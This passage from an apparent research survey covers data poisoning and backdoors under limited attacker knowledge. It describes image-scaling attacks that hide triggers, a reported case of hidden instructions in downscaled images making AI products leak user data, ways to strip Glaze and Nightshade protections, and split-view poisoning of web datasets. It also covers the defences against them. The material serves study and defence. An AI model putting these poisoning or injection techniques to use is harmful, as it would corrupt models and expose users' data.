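The image test did not hide the preprocessing from the attacker. Knowing a single preprocessing step can determine whether an image attack works, such as the scaling algorithm in attacks that appear only after the image is resized.

Suciu and colleagues concluded that keeping features secret was the most promising defence for linear classifiers. Security companies already did this by mixing published features with undisclosed ones. The defences that looked for bad training data performed poorly on Drebin. Reject on Negative Impact, which removes examples that make a model perform worse, stopped none of the successful attacks on which the researchers could test it. A version that measured the effect on the target alone stopped 15%. A third method, which had small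 models vote on each example, rejected the entire training set.

### What the attacker can actually change

Limiting the attacker's leverage, meaning which features it could alter, lowered the success rate on Drebin from 50% to 32%. The attacker in that test could alter only features taken from an app's manifest, a file that lists its permissions and components, and these made up about 40% of all features. On images, limited leverage did not reduce success and in one test raised it to 78%, perhaps because smaller changes made the poison less conspicuous.

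Being able to write to the raw data may give an attacker little influence over a model. One model used Twitter posts and public databases to predict which software vulnerabilities would be exploited. The attacker could not add vulnerabilities to the databases or change their entries, and could only post tweets about existing vulnerabilities with no known exploit, using words likely to appear in discussion of the target. StingRay succeeded in just 6% of these attacks, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

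The other model predicted data breaches from signs of poor security, such as a company's machines appearing on blacklists. An attacker could not change the size of a company's network but could get its addresses blacklisted, for example by sending spam from its servers. The success rate was 63% in the scenario with more leverage and 5% in the one with less.

An attacker must also be able to build the poison. A simulation can give an app a new feature by changing a 0 to a 1, but a real app has to remain a valid file, pass through the developer's feature extraction and receive the label the attacker needs. Suciu and colleagues tested whether manifest-only attacks could meet these requirements. They worked out how Drebin extracted its features, added entries from the target apps to the manifests of benign apps, and repackaged the results.

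They planned 25,482 poisoned apps. In 5,850 cases they could not produce a valid app, because Drebin's feature names did not properly match manifest entries. They sent the other 19,632 to VirusTotal, the malware-scanning service that had supplied Drebin's labels. For 7,785 of these, the original benign label was no longer reliable, probably because antivirus products had since begun to detect the underlying app. Of the remaining 11,847, VirusTotal classified 10,536 (89%) as benign.

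Only 41% of the planned apps therefore ended up as valid files with the required label. An attacker who started from apps that VirusTotal still considered benign could expect about 69%, if the two remaining causes of failure were independent. Either way, a simulation that inserts feature vectors directly into the training set overstates the number of poisoned items an outsider can deliver. VirusTotal's verdict also doesn't guarantee that a developer will collect the app.

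### An attacker who sees no data

All the surrogates so far contained data like the victim's. In *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners*, Beatson, Wang and Liu (2016) asked what an attacker could prove without seeing the training set or knowing the algorithm. Their blind attacker also doesn't know the exact distribution behind the data, only a family of distributions that includes it. One of their motives was privacy, since a person might want to submit false information to stop an online service from inferring their income or medical history.

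In the mimic attack, the false data come from the same family as the true data. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, and the learner has to find out which. If the true rate is 70% and the attacker mixes in an equal amount of data from a 30% coin, half of all tosses will be heads. The same happens if the true and false coins are reversed, so no algorithm can tell the two cases apart, however many tosses there are. If only 40% of the data are false, heads make up 54% of the tosses in one case and 46% in the other. The learner can still distinguish them, but needs many more tosses than it would without the false data.

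Let *n* be the number of training examples and *ε* the poison rate. For poison rates between 25% and 50%, Beatson and colleagues proved that the attack reduces the effective number of examples to:

> *n* · (1 − 2*ε*)² / *ε*

For a thousand examples at a poison rate of 40%, the proven lower limit on the learner's worst-case error is what the standard bound would give for about a hundred clean examples. The equivalent number of clean examples is about 530 at a poison rate of 30% and zero at 50%. At 25%, the formula gives the full thousand, so it implies no reduction.

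Mimicry is less useful if the learner knows exactly which distribution the attacker used. Beatson and colleagues also analysed an attacker who spreads false data uniformly over all possible values. If those values occupy a range of size 1, the effective number of examples becomes *n*(1 − *ε*)²/*ε*. This is smaller than the number of genuine examples, *n*(1 − *ε*), only when more than half of the data are false.

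These results help a blind attacker less than they may seem to. The mimic bound covers the worst combination of true and false distributions, but an attacker who does not know the true distribution could happen to choose false data that match it, which would help the learner. The model also omits preprocessing, so every false example reaches training unchanged. However, the 25% threshold is only where this proof stops giving a useful bound, and a different blind attack might work at lower rates. StingRay needed less than 1% poison on Drebin, but it had a much narrower aim and, at its most successful, complete knowledge of the target.

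### Knowledge withheld and success lost

The experiments on attacker knowledge date from 2008 to 2018, and none involved a language model. They still show which gaps in an attacker's knowledge can matter, but their percentages do not apply to current systems.

For language models, not knowing the size of the training set may also hinder an attacker. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack whose effect depended on the proportion of poisoned samples rather than their absolute number. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked as well as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. The experiment varied the amount of poison rather than the attacker's knowledge, but it suggests that an attacker who cannot see how much clean data the developer has would not know how many samples to plant. Earlier studies had found that the absolute number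 mattered, so this difficulty may not apply to every attack.

The rows for Drebin and images give the share of attacks that succeeded against the victim's model.

| What the attacker lacked | Target and source | Result with it | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current volume on the entry link | PCA traffic detector, Rubinstein and colleagues | More missed floods | Fewer missed floods for the same extra traffic |
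| Training files, replaced by an equal number from the same collection | LASSO for PDF malware, Xiao and colleagues | Error of about 20% at a 20% poison rate | No substantial difference |
| 90% of the training set | Drebin, Suciu and colleagues | 50% | 27% |
| The whole training set, replaced by about half as many apps | Drebin | 50% | 29% |
| The training method | Drebin | 50% | 33% |
| 40% of the features | Drebin | 50% | 12% |
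| 80% of the features | Drebin | 50% | 3% |
| Control of features outside the manifest | Drebin | 50% | 32% |
| 39% or 66% of each image | Image classifier, Suciu and colleagues | 70% | 63% or 71% |
| The data, their exact distribution and the algorithm | Any learner unsure of the false distribution, Beatson and colleagues | Not studied | Mimic bound shows a loss only above a 25% poison rate |

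## Image changes that appear only after resizing

Preprocessing was an obstacle for most of the attackers described so far, but an image-scaling attack relies on it to produce the poison. The attacker alters a large image so slightly that it still looks normal, and the planted content appears only when the developer's software shrinks the image. Developers shrink images because many image-recognition networks accept only one input size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, and most photographs are larger.

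Qixue Xiao and colleagues (not the group that studied feature selection) introduced image-scaling attacks in 2019. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) then studied how these attacks could hide poison from a person inspecting the training images.

### The smallest change that gives a chosen result

The attacker starts with a source image *S*, which an inspector should see, and a small target image *T*, on which the model should train. The attacker then looks for the smallest change *Δ* that makes the source shrink to the target:

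> choose *Δ* to minimize ‖*Δ*‖², subject to |scale(*S* + *Δ*) − *T*| ≤ *ε* at every pixel

Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Quiring and Rieck set *ε* to 1, so each pixel in the shrunken image could differ from the target by at most one level.

The attacker knows the pipeline *g* and needs a raw item *r* such that *g*(*r*) is the planned poison. The nested problem can therefore be solved in two steps. The attacker first designs the poison as if for a direct attack, then solves for a raw image that *g* turns into that poison. The second step needs no training runs or knowledge of the model, because each pixel of the shrunken image is a weighted sum of source pixels. Quadratic programming, a standard optimization method, can find the smallest change to the source image that produces the poison.

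### Why some algorithms skip most pixels

A scaling algorithm computes each new pixel from a small window of old ones, then moves the window along to compute the next. The length of each step is the scaling ratio *β*, the old width divided by the new width. If the window is narrower than the step, the algorithm never reads the pixels in between. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, identified this gap as the root cause of scaling attacks. For a square image and a window *w* pixels wide:

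> share of pixels read ≤ (*w* / *β*)²

Shrinking an image from 256 by 256 to 32 by 32 pixels turns each 8 by 8 block into one pixel. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies one pixel from each block, so it reads only 1,024 of the original 65,536. Area scaling averages all 64 pixels in each block.

Suppose an attacker wants a block of 64 pixels, each with the value 200, to shrink to one black pixel. If the image is resized with nearest-neighbour scaling, the attacker only has to blacken the one pixel that the algorithm reads. This lowers the block's average brightness by about 3 levels, which is hard to see. Area scaling averages all 64 pixels, so changing one pixel shifts the result by at most 255/64, or about 4 levels. The attacker would have to blacken the whole block, which would be visible in the large image.

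Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three widely used image libraries, in versions from around 2019. At a ratio of 8, their windows have these widths in pixels:

| Algorithm | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| Area | 8 | 8 | 8 |

When an image is shrunk by a factor of 8, a scaling window narrower than 8 pixels skips some of the original pixels. Pillow's bilinear and bicubic algorithms avoid these gaps by widening the window as the scaling ratio grows, while OpenCV and TensorFlow keep the width fixed. Bilinear scaling was the default in the machine-learning frameworks TensorFlow, Caffe and PyTorch. Caffe used OpenCV for scaling, and PyTorch used Pillow.

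When the ratio of source size to output size was a whole number, TensorFlow's bilinear and bicubic scaling centred each window exactly on one pixel and gave the neighbours no weight, so both acted like nearest-neighbour scaling. OpenCV does the same when the ratio is an odd whole number. An attacker who can choose the size of the source image can therefore choose a ratio that makes the attack easier.

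### A hidden square in CIFAR-10

Quiring and Rieck tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, with 40,000 pictures for training. They enlarged the pictures to 256 by 256 to leave room for hidden changes. TensorFlow 1.13 then shrank them again with bilinear scaling, which uses 1 pixel in 64 at this ratio.

Quiring and Rieck added a trigger, a black square in the lower left corner, to some training pictures and changed the labels of those pictures to a target class. They repeated the experiment for each of the ten classes. When they poisoned 5% of the training pictures, the network classified pictures with the trigger as the target class almost every time, and its accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. Hiding the square with a scaling attack did not lower the success rate, which is expected because the network trained on almost the same small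 pictures that a direct attacker would have inserted.

The hidden square left some noise in the corner of the large picture, though Quiring and Rieck thought a quick check would probably miss it. An inspector might still notice a changed label, such as "frog" on a picture of a ship, even without seeing the trigger.

*Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a version without this weakness. The attacker submits correctly labelled photographs of a system administrator. When shrunk, each becomes a picture of someone else wearing black-framed glasses. A face-recognition model trained on these photographs learns to identify anyone in such glasses as the administrator. The attacker can then activate the backdoor by wearing the glasses, without a scaling attack on the finished model.

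Quiring and Rieck also tested an attack that did not change the labels. For example, to make the network classify a particular dog as a cat, the attacker blends a copy of the dog at 30% opacity into many pictures of cats. The dog is normally visible on close inspection, but a scaling attack makes it appear only after the pictures are shrunk. The full-size pictures contain a faint noise that the researchers could not see even up close. Hiding the blended images this way reduced the success rate only slightly in tests on 50 pairs of classes.

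Whether people notice the changes depends on the scaling library and on the ratio of the source image's width to the resized image's width. Quiring and colleagues showed 36 people images whose entire content changed on shrinking. For OpenCV and TensorFlow, the participants missed most of the hidden images once the ratio exceeded 5. For a network with 224-pixel inputs, that means a source image more than 1,120 pixels wide. They always spotted the hidden images made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling. Kelly and Flanery (2024), in *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, gave people a poorly performing model trained on attacked images. Few suspected an attack, and even after learning of it, participants could not reliably tell the attacked images from clean ones.

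### Why the first detectors missed small triggers

Qixue Xiao and colleagues proposed two automatic checks. Both shrink an image, enlarge the result to the original size and compare it with the original. If the image hides something, the enlarged copy should look different.

The histogram check converts both versions to greyscale and counts the pixels at each of the 256 brightness levels. The colour-scattering check measures the average distance between the pixels at each level and the centre of the image. Each check produces 256 numbers for each version and flags the image if the two sets differ too much.

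A small trigger barely affects these totals. A hidden square of 4 by 4 pixels in the 32 by 32 picture covers only 1.6% of the enlarged copy, and the rest of the copy matches the original. Quiring and Rieck found that neither check reliably detected the hidden squares.

The checks did better on the blended pictures, where the change covers the whole image. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean pictures, the histogram check caught 94.5% of the attacks and colour scattering caught 48.2%. But an attacker who knows about the histogram check can first adjust the target's brightness levels to match those of the source. This adjustment made detection much less reliable and hardly affected the poisoning's success.

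### What happens after a wrong guess

The attacker has to know the scaling algorithm and the network's input size. Quiring and Rieck considered this plausible for an insider, or for a contractor who trains the model for the developer. Outsiders have to guess, but there are few likely options. Kim and colleagues note that VGG, ResNet, GoogleNet and MobileNet all take 224 by 224 pixel images, and that most services use one of a few common scaling algorithms.

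Qixue Xiao and colleagues showed that an attacker can also work out both settings by sending test images to a finished system. A poisoning attacker cannot query a model that has not been trained yet, but might be able to query an earlier one, whose settings the developer may have kept.

Quiring and Rieck did not test wrong guesses, but their effect can be worked out from the sampling formulas that Quiring and colleagues published for each library. Suppose the attacker expects TensorFlow to shrink images from 256 by 256 pixels to 32 by 32. TensorFlow would read only the pixels where rows and columns 0, 8, 16 and so on cross, so the attacker changes only those pixels.

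- If TensorFlow shrinks the images to 64 by 64 instead, it reads every fourth row and column. Only a quarter of the pixels it reads in the trigger area are black, so the network sees a grid of dots and no square.
- If OpenCV shrinks the images to 32 by 32 with bilinear scaling, it reads rows and columns 3 and 4, 11 and 12, and so on. It misses every changed pixel, so the trigger vanishes even though the attacker was right about both the algorithm and the size.

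Cropping an image before scaling would also shift the positions that the scaling algorithm reads. When the trigger vanishes, a picture with a changed label becomes an ordinary labelling error, like the kettle complaint after the text filter removed its capitals.

An attacker who is unsure of the model's input size can prepare for several. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) describes how to hide three small images in one photograph so that each appears when the photograph is resized to a different input size. The resulting backdoors succeeded 100% of the time, the same rate as ordinary visible ones. The method covers only sizes the attacker has listed in advance, whereas *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026) describes changes intended to survive any resizing.

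### Closing the gap in the scaling step

Quiring and colleagues proposed two ways to prevent the attack, the simpler of which is to resize images with an algorithm that reads every pixel, such as area scaling. They tried to defeat area scaling with two new attacks, one that changed all the pixels in a block slightly and another that changed a few of them as much as possible. Both attacks produced the target after shrinking, but they overwrote so much of the source that the target was visible in every large image. The second attack typically had to change around half of the pixels.

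They also attacked Pillow's scaling, which uses wide windows, and limited large changes to a few pixels to keep the result inconspicuous. The success rate fell to 0% for bilinear scaling and 0.83% for bicubic, and the one successful attack left obvious traces.

Area scaling is slower than nearest-neighbour scaling and can blur detail that a model needs. It also leaves faint traces of the attack, since the changed pixels still count towards the average. These traces were too weak to make a trained network classify the image as the target, but they sometimes stopped it from recognizing the original. Quiring and colleagues did not test whether a network trained on many such images could learn from the traces.

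Their second defence repairs the image before a vulnerable algorithm shrinks it. A filter replaces each pixel that the algorithm will read with the median of the surrounding pixels that it will not read, using a window twice as wide as the scaling ratio. At a ratio of 8, the window contains about 250 such pixels, and an attacker would have to change roughly half of them to control the median.

The median filter stopped every standard attack and restored the network's original prediction for at least 99.6% of the attacked images. It left at least 98.9% of predictions on clean images unchanged. Attacks designed to get around the filter left clear traces once they changed 20% of the pixels in each window. The filter takes longer as the resizing ratio grows, but was still almost ten times faster than running the VGG19 network on the image. A faster version, which uses a random nearby pixel instead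 of the median, preserved as few as 89% of predictions on clean images.

These defences need no knowledge of the trigger or the poisoned model, but they do not reveal that someone has tampered with the dataset, and they do not correct false labels.

### Better detectors and their limits

Kim and colleagues built *Decamouflage* to find attacked images without altering clean ones. It runs three tests and takes a majority vote. The first shrinks and enlarges the image, as before, but compares the two versions more directly. The second replaces each pixel with the darkest one nearby, which tends to expose the hidden image. The third checks for regular patterns in the image's frequency spectrum, which describes the image as a sum of waves. A scaling attack changes pixels at regular intervals, which adds peaks to the spectrum.

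*Decamouflage* distinguished 1,000 attacked images from 1,000 clean ones with 99.9% accuracy when tuned on examples of the attack, and 99.8% when tuned on clean images alone. Each of its tests took 3 to 174 milliseconds per image on an ordinary computer. But every attack in the evaluation replaced the whole image, and none hid a small trigger.

*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) retested the older methods and added new ones. Ordinary photographs often have several peaks too, so counting peaks was no better than guessing. The new frequency tests calculate where a scaling attack would put its peaks and examine only those places. Another new test repairs the image with the median filter, then compares the original and repaired versions patch by patch. The table gives each method's accuracy on equal numbers of attacked and clean images,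 so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Whole image replaced | Small black square added |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from expected peaks (new) | 100% | 81.0% |
| Strength at expected peaks (new) | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Patch-by-patch comparison (new) | 96.5% | 76.4% |
| Histogram | 98.9% | 50.4% |
| Colour scattering | 55.9% | 51.6% |
| Counting peaks, from *Decamouflage* | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Accuracy also varied with the trigger. The best method for small triggers scored 93.0% on a somewhat larger black circle but only 78.8% on a rainbow-coloured box.

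For a poisoned dataset, the share of triggers a detection method misses matters more than its overall accuracy. The 89.8% score came with false alarms on about 1% of clean images, which means the method caught about 81% of the black squares. If it performed equally well on 40,000 images, 2,000 of them poisoned, it would miss about 390 poisoned images and wrongly flag about 400 clean ones. Removing every flagged image would cut the poison rate from 5% to about 1%.

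An attacker who knows about the frequency tests can weaken the peaks they look for. When the researchers did this in images with small triggers, the peak-strength test's accuracy fell from 87% to 48%, while the backdoor worked as often as before. Comparisons based on the median filter should be harder to evade, but they were already less accurate on small triggers, and an attacker might spread a trigger over several patches to avoid detection. Quiring, Müller and Rieck recommended combining the two approaches and using detection alongside prevention.

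### Scaling in current systems

idw's *Computer Scientists at TU Braunschweig Develop Defence Against Image-Scaling Attacks* (August 2020) quoted Rieck as saying that nobody had yet reported a real attack. Vulnerable scaling was still in use in 2025, when Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* described successful attacks on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and other products. The images looked harmless at full size, but shrinking them revealed written instructions to the model. In one case, the instructions caused the system to send a user's private data to the attacker.

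These attacks were indirect prompt injections against models that had already been trained. They show that the defences of 2020 had not reached every commercial product, but not how developers shrink images for training in 2025 or 2026, which depends on the library, version and settings in each pipeline. The window widths above come from library versions that are now about seven years old.

*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, a 2022 paper by Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, reports that most scaling defences fail against its attack on finished models, which exploits weaknesses in the scaling step and the model together. The attack relies on the finished model's answers, which someone poisoning a future model does not have.

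*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) describes images with text that a model reads only at low resolution. The attack succeeded 68% of the time without any defence and 67 to 69% of the time with generic preprocessing. A detector that compares the text visible at several resolutions lowered the success rate from 61% to 24% on a separate set of test images. It rejected 40% of the attack images and no clean ones, but its rejection rate for attack images fell to 27.5% when the attacker adapted to it.

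## Image changes that must survive an unknown pipeline

Artists who alter their own pictures before posting them have far more to guess than someone planning an image-scaling attack, who must guess only a few settings. The artists do not know who will collect the pictures, which model will train on them, or how the trainer will crop, compress or clean them first. They can make these alterations with two free tools from one team at the University of Chicago. Artists use Glaze to stop a model from imitating their style, and Nightshade to damage what a model learns about a subject, such as dogs.

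Both tools work against text-to-image models, which generate images from written prompts. Researchers studying the tools usually treat the artist as the defender and the trainer as the attacker. In data poisoning terms, the roles are reversed, because the artist plants the altered data and the trainer preprocesses it.

### Moving the features but not the picture

A text-to-image model uses a feature extractor, written Φ, to compress each picture into a list of numbers called features. The model learns to predict these features from the caption, and a decoder turns the predicted features back into a picture. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) exploits the fact that a change to a picture too small to notice can still change its features a lot.

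Glaze first picks a target style that differs clearly from the artist's own. It then has an existing model redraw the artwork *x* in that style, which gives a picture Ω(*x*) with the same content. Finally, it looks for a small change *δ* that brings the features of the original close to those of the redrawn version:

> choose *δ* to minimize ‖Φ(*x* + *δ*) − Φ(Ω(*x*))‖², subject to visible change ≤ *p*

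The limit *p* caps the visible change to a picture, using an automatic estimate of how different two pictures look to a person. At *p* = 0.05, the limit in most of the experiments, more than 92% of 1,156 surveyed artists were willing to post the altered picture in place of the original.

Nightshade shifts an image's features toward a different subject instead of a different style. A photograph of a dog still looks like a dog and still has the caption "dog", but its features resemble those of, say, a cat. *GLEAN* (2024), a paper on removing such changes, describes the results as text-image pairs that look consistent although the image's features do not match the text. A model trained on enough of these pairs starts to draw the wrong animal when asked for a dog.

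Both tools only compare features instead of trying to solve the nested problem of poisoning, so they need no training run. Glaze takes about 1.2 minutes per picture on a graphics processor. The artist does need a feature extractor for the comparison, and uses a public one as a surrogate because the trainer's may be private.

A simplified extractor shows why this can work. Suppose one feature of the surrogate is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, with each weight either +0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 2 levels in the direction of its weight moves the feature by 200, while random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and move it by about 2. If the trainer's extractor has weights of the same size, but their signs match the surrogate's on only 60% of the pixels, the same change still moves the trainer's feature by 40. Real extractors are not simple sums, but a change that affects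 one also affects another for a similar reason when both have learned to respond to similar patterns.

### Why fewer than a hundred images can be enough

The crudest way to corrupt a concept is to post mislabeled images, such as pictures of cats captioned "dog". Nightshade's designers found that this took 500 to 1,000 images per concept and that a filter could easily spot them. Nightshade instead uses optimized images, and fewer than 100 of them can corrupt a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used open model, according to the summary in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

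Such a small number can matter because training examples are spread thinly over many concepts. Suppose a training set holds a billion images, of which 2,000 have captions that mention a harp. A hundred poisoned harp images would make up 0.00001% of the set but nearly 5% of the harp images, and the share within the concept is the poison rate that matters here.

Poisoned images must first get into the training set. Shan and colleagues describe the curation of large image collections as minimal, consisting mostly of removing images with very short captions or captions that score poorly on an automatic test of how well they match the picture. This test catches a picture of a cat captioned "dog". A Nightshade change therefore has to mislead the extractor inside the trained model without also misleading the model that computes the score. If it misleads both, the caption may score poorly and the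 image may be removed. Glaze probably avoids this problem because it doesn't alter the subject. An automatic captioning model still described the protected artworks correctly.

### When the surrogate is wrong

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze against a forger who fine-tunes a general model on one artist's pictures and then generates new ones in that artist's style. They used art by four working artists and 195 historical ones, and two models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL·E-mega. Other artists compared samples of the imitations with genuine works and rated how well the protection had worked. The table gives the share who rated it successful or very successful.

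| Condition (general model is Stable Diffusion unless stated) | Rated successful |
|---|---|
| No Glaze | 4 to 5% |
| Glaze, same feature extractor as the forger | 93 to 94% |
| Glaze, different feature extractor | above 90.2% |
| Glaze, commercial imitation service with an unknown model | above 92.1% |
| Glaze on only a quarter of the artist's pictures | 87.2% |
| Forger adds noise or JPEG compression before training | above 87.4% |
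| The same, with the finished imitations then denoised or upscaled | above 85.3% |

Using a different feature extractor from the forger's lowered Glaze's success by only a few percentage points, even when the two extractors differed in both design and training data. StingRay lost much more on Android malware when its surrogate lacked features. The comparison is loose, because a Glaze user needs only a visible departure from the artist's style, not a particular wrong answer from the model. The raters also counted an imitation as a failure if its quality was poor.

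The test on the commercial service Scenario.gg comes closest to an unknown pipeline, since the researchers knew neither its model nor its training method. However, the extractor is only one of the trainer's choices. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a standard public script instead of the one Glaze's designers had used. Glaze's protection became much weaker, although the two scripts differed mainly in library, model and settings, and neither contained any step to counter Glaze.

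### Noise followed by upscaling

Hönig and colleagues measured this with a stricter comparison. They protected 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and fine-tuned a model on them. They then generated pictures for ten prompts and paired each with one from a model trained on the unprotected originals. Five paid annotators per pair chose the better picture, once for quality and once for style. The success rate is the share of choices that went to the picture from the model trained on protected art. A rate of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a rate near 0% means it worked.

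In Glaze's own evaluation, imitations of protected art succeeded in 6% of cases, and imitations of unprotected art failed in 4%. An imitation of protected art could beat one of unprotected art only in those cases, so it should have won at most 10% of the time. Hönig and colleagues measured 30%, using the standard script and making no attempt to remove the protection.

They then cleaned the protected pictures before training. One method added a little random noise. Another, DiffPure, used an image model to redraw each picture from a noisy version. The most effective was noisy upscaling, which adds random noise and then runs a public upscaling model trained to enlarge noisy images. The noise masks the fine pattern that protects the picture, and the upscaler replaces both with new detail because it cannot distinguish them.

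Noisy upscaling reached a median success rate above 40% against each of Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%). When the forger chose the best of four methods for each picture, the results for most artists were as good as imitations of unprotected art. However, this comparison gave the forger four attempts and the baseline only one.

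Glaze's designers had also tested noise and upscaling and found little effect. Two differences probably explain the disagreement. First, the designers describe running the denoiser and the upscaler on the finished imitations, after the model had already learned from damaged pictures. Second, they used JPEG compression before upscaling, and the upscaler magnifies the blocky traces that compression leaves. Hönig and colleagues discovered this when they replaced the compression with random noise.

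The annotators were not artists. Most artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Protection also varied considerably between artists, and an artist cannot check how well a picture will be protected.

Hönig and colleagues did not test Nightshade, which makes the same general kind of changes as the tools they tested. A forger can clean 18 pictures with little effort, but Nightshade's usual target, a company that trains on billions, would have to run an upscaler on every picture or find the altered ones first.

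### Detectors trained on the tools themselves

Altered images are easy to detect for someone who has the tool that made them. Shan and colleagues had tried a detector that was given only 20 genuine works by an artist and looked for outliers. It found fewer than 53% of the Glaze images, and more than a third of its alarms were false. Anyone can download the tools and produce as many altered images as they like, so Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, trained a detector on such examples. It recognized 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms on clean ones.

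*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains how the method works. A neural network learns to ignore what a picture shows and to reconstruct only the added pattern *δ̂*. The detector then computes the entropy of this reconstruction, a measure of how varied its values are:

> *H* = −Σᵥ *p*ᵥ log₂ *p*ᵥ

Here *p*ᵥ is the share of the reconstruction with the value *v*. A blank reconstruction has an entropy of 0, and one split evenly among four values has an entropy of 2. If *H* is above a threshold, LightShed flags the image and subtracts *δ̂* to recover a clean version. This works because the tools' patterns are more regular than the images that contain them.

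At the reported rate, the detector would miss about two Nightshade images in 10,000, so it would probably catch every image in an attack that used a hundred. That rate applies to patterns like those in the detector's training examples. Foerster and colleagues report that one model can recognize several tools, but a new tool could add a different kind of pattern.

A trainer who detects the poisoned images and discards them defeats the poisoning, but also leaves the artists' work out of the training data, which is what many of them wanted. To defeat both aims, the trainer has to clean the images and keep them.

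By 2026, a trainer no longer needed a specialized remover. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with a request such as "Denoise the image". They ran eight case studies covering six kinds of protection. In the four that included a comparison with specialized removers, the general models did better each time, and in a user study on Mist they clearly outperformed LightShed. Larger and newer models removed more. The results for the first four case studies are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of eight prompt combinations, and a real trainer might not know which one works best.

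### The designers' replies

IMPRESS (2023) was the first tool built to remove style protection from images. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), Glaze's designers objected that IMPRESS had been evaluated with automatic scores instead of human judges and that it worked poorly on artists the model did not already know. Hönig and colleagues designed their study to address both objections, and neither applies to its results.

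The team then released Glaze 2.1, which specifically resists the methods in that study. Version 2.0, released after the user study ended, did not. According to *GLEAN*, the team also argued that noisy upscaling and DiffPure lose information, which reduces picture quality. The loss could matter to a forger who needs fine detail, but the annotators' preferences suggest that most viewers would hardly notice it. *GLEAN* describes a remover trained on images from version 2.1 and calls the results promising.

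### The artist moves first

Shan and colleagues conceded from the start that Glaze would not be "future-proof". An artist has to alter a picture before publishing it, but a trainer can save the picture and choose the preprocessing years later, after studying the tool. A new version of Glaze protects only new pictures. Even if the artist replaces the old files, copies may remain in web archives or on a forger's disk, along with everything the artist posted before the tool existed.

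Minimizing the average loss over the possible pipelines *g*, as in the earlier formula, assumes that the developer chooses without regard to the poison. A trainer who knows about the tool will choose the pipeline that hurts the artist most, so the artist's problem becomes:

> choose *r* to minimize the largest value of *J*(train(*g*(*R* ∪ {*r*}))) over every *g* that leaves the pictures usable

The artist's only real protection is that a cleaned picture must still be good enough to learn a style from. Blurring a picture to a grey smear would remove any change, but nobody could learn a style from the result. Glaze's designers relied on this when they argued that cleaning ruins quality. Their argument weakens as image models improve, because a better model can discard more of the original pixels and still return a good picture.

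Pleimling and colleagues included the removal step when computing the changes for two protection methods, so that the changes would survive it, but they could still remove them. They thought it more promising to place the change in a picture's broad, smooth variations, which denoising tends to preserve. The VINE watermark does this, but cropping the picture by 0.7% destroyed the watermark.

Having to publish an altered image before the other side responds is a bigger disadvantage for protection than for poisoning. A style protection fails once one forger removes it, whereas Nightshade needs only one trainer who doesn't check for poisoned images. A company that trained on such images before a detector existed would have to clean its data and retrain.

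### Downloads and real models

Users downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times within five days of its release, Zhang and colleagues report. In a survey of Reddit posts up to June 2026, they found that communities devoted to debating AI still discussed altering images. Of the actions against AI discussed there, 55.8% concerned web crawling or training data, mainly through Glaze-style image changes, and 4.6% involved data poisoning. These counts of downloads and discussions do not measure how many altered pictures reached a training set or got past its filters. Zhang and colleagues traced only text and code from other tools into web archives.

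None of these studies measured an effect of Nightshade on a production image model. The closest evidence comes from the Glaze test on Scenario.gg, where altered pictures spoiled the output of a commercial service. But the researchers uploaded those pictures themselves, and the damage was limited to the custom models that the service trained on them.

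## Changing web sources before a dataset is collected

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied how altered content gets from the web into a training set, a step that the research on Nightshade leaves out. In hundreds of earlier papers, researchers had assumed that an attacker could change the training data and studied the effects. Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider with little money or skill could get chosen content into a large public dataset without guessing which parts of the web its makers would collect. They found two ways, one using the list of sources that the maintainers publish and the other using the time of collection, which an outsider can predict.

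### Links that outlive their owners

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish only an index, which is a list of links with a caption for each, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage them from handing out copies of the images. LAION-5B, for example, lists more than five billion links to images that would fill several hundred terabytes. Anyone who wants to train on the images has to download them from the original websites, often years after the curators did.

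Suppose a bakery's website has a photograph captioned "apple tart on a plate", and a curator adds the link and caption to a dataset's index in 2021. The bakery closes and stops paying for its domain name. A stranger buys the name and puts a different picture at the same address. Everyone who later downloads the dataset gets the stranger's picture with the bakery's caption.

Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the trainer see different content at the same link. The attacker cannot edit the captions or add links, but does not need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because the replacement stays in place for as long as the attacker pays for the domain.

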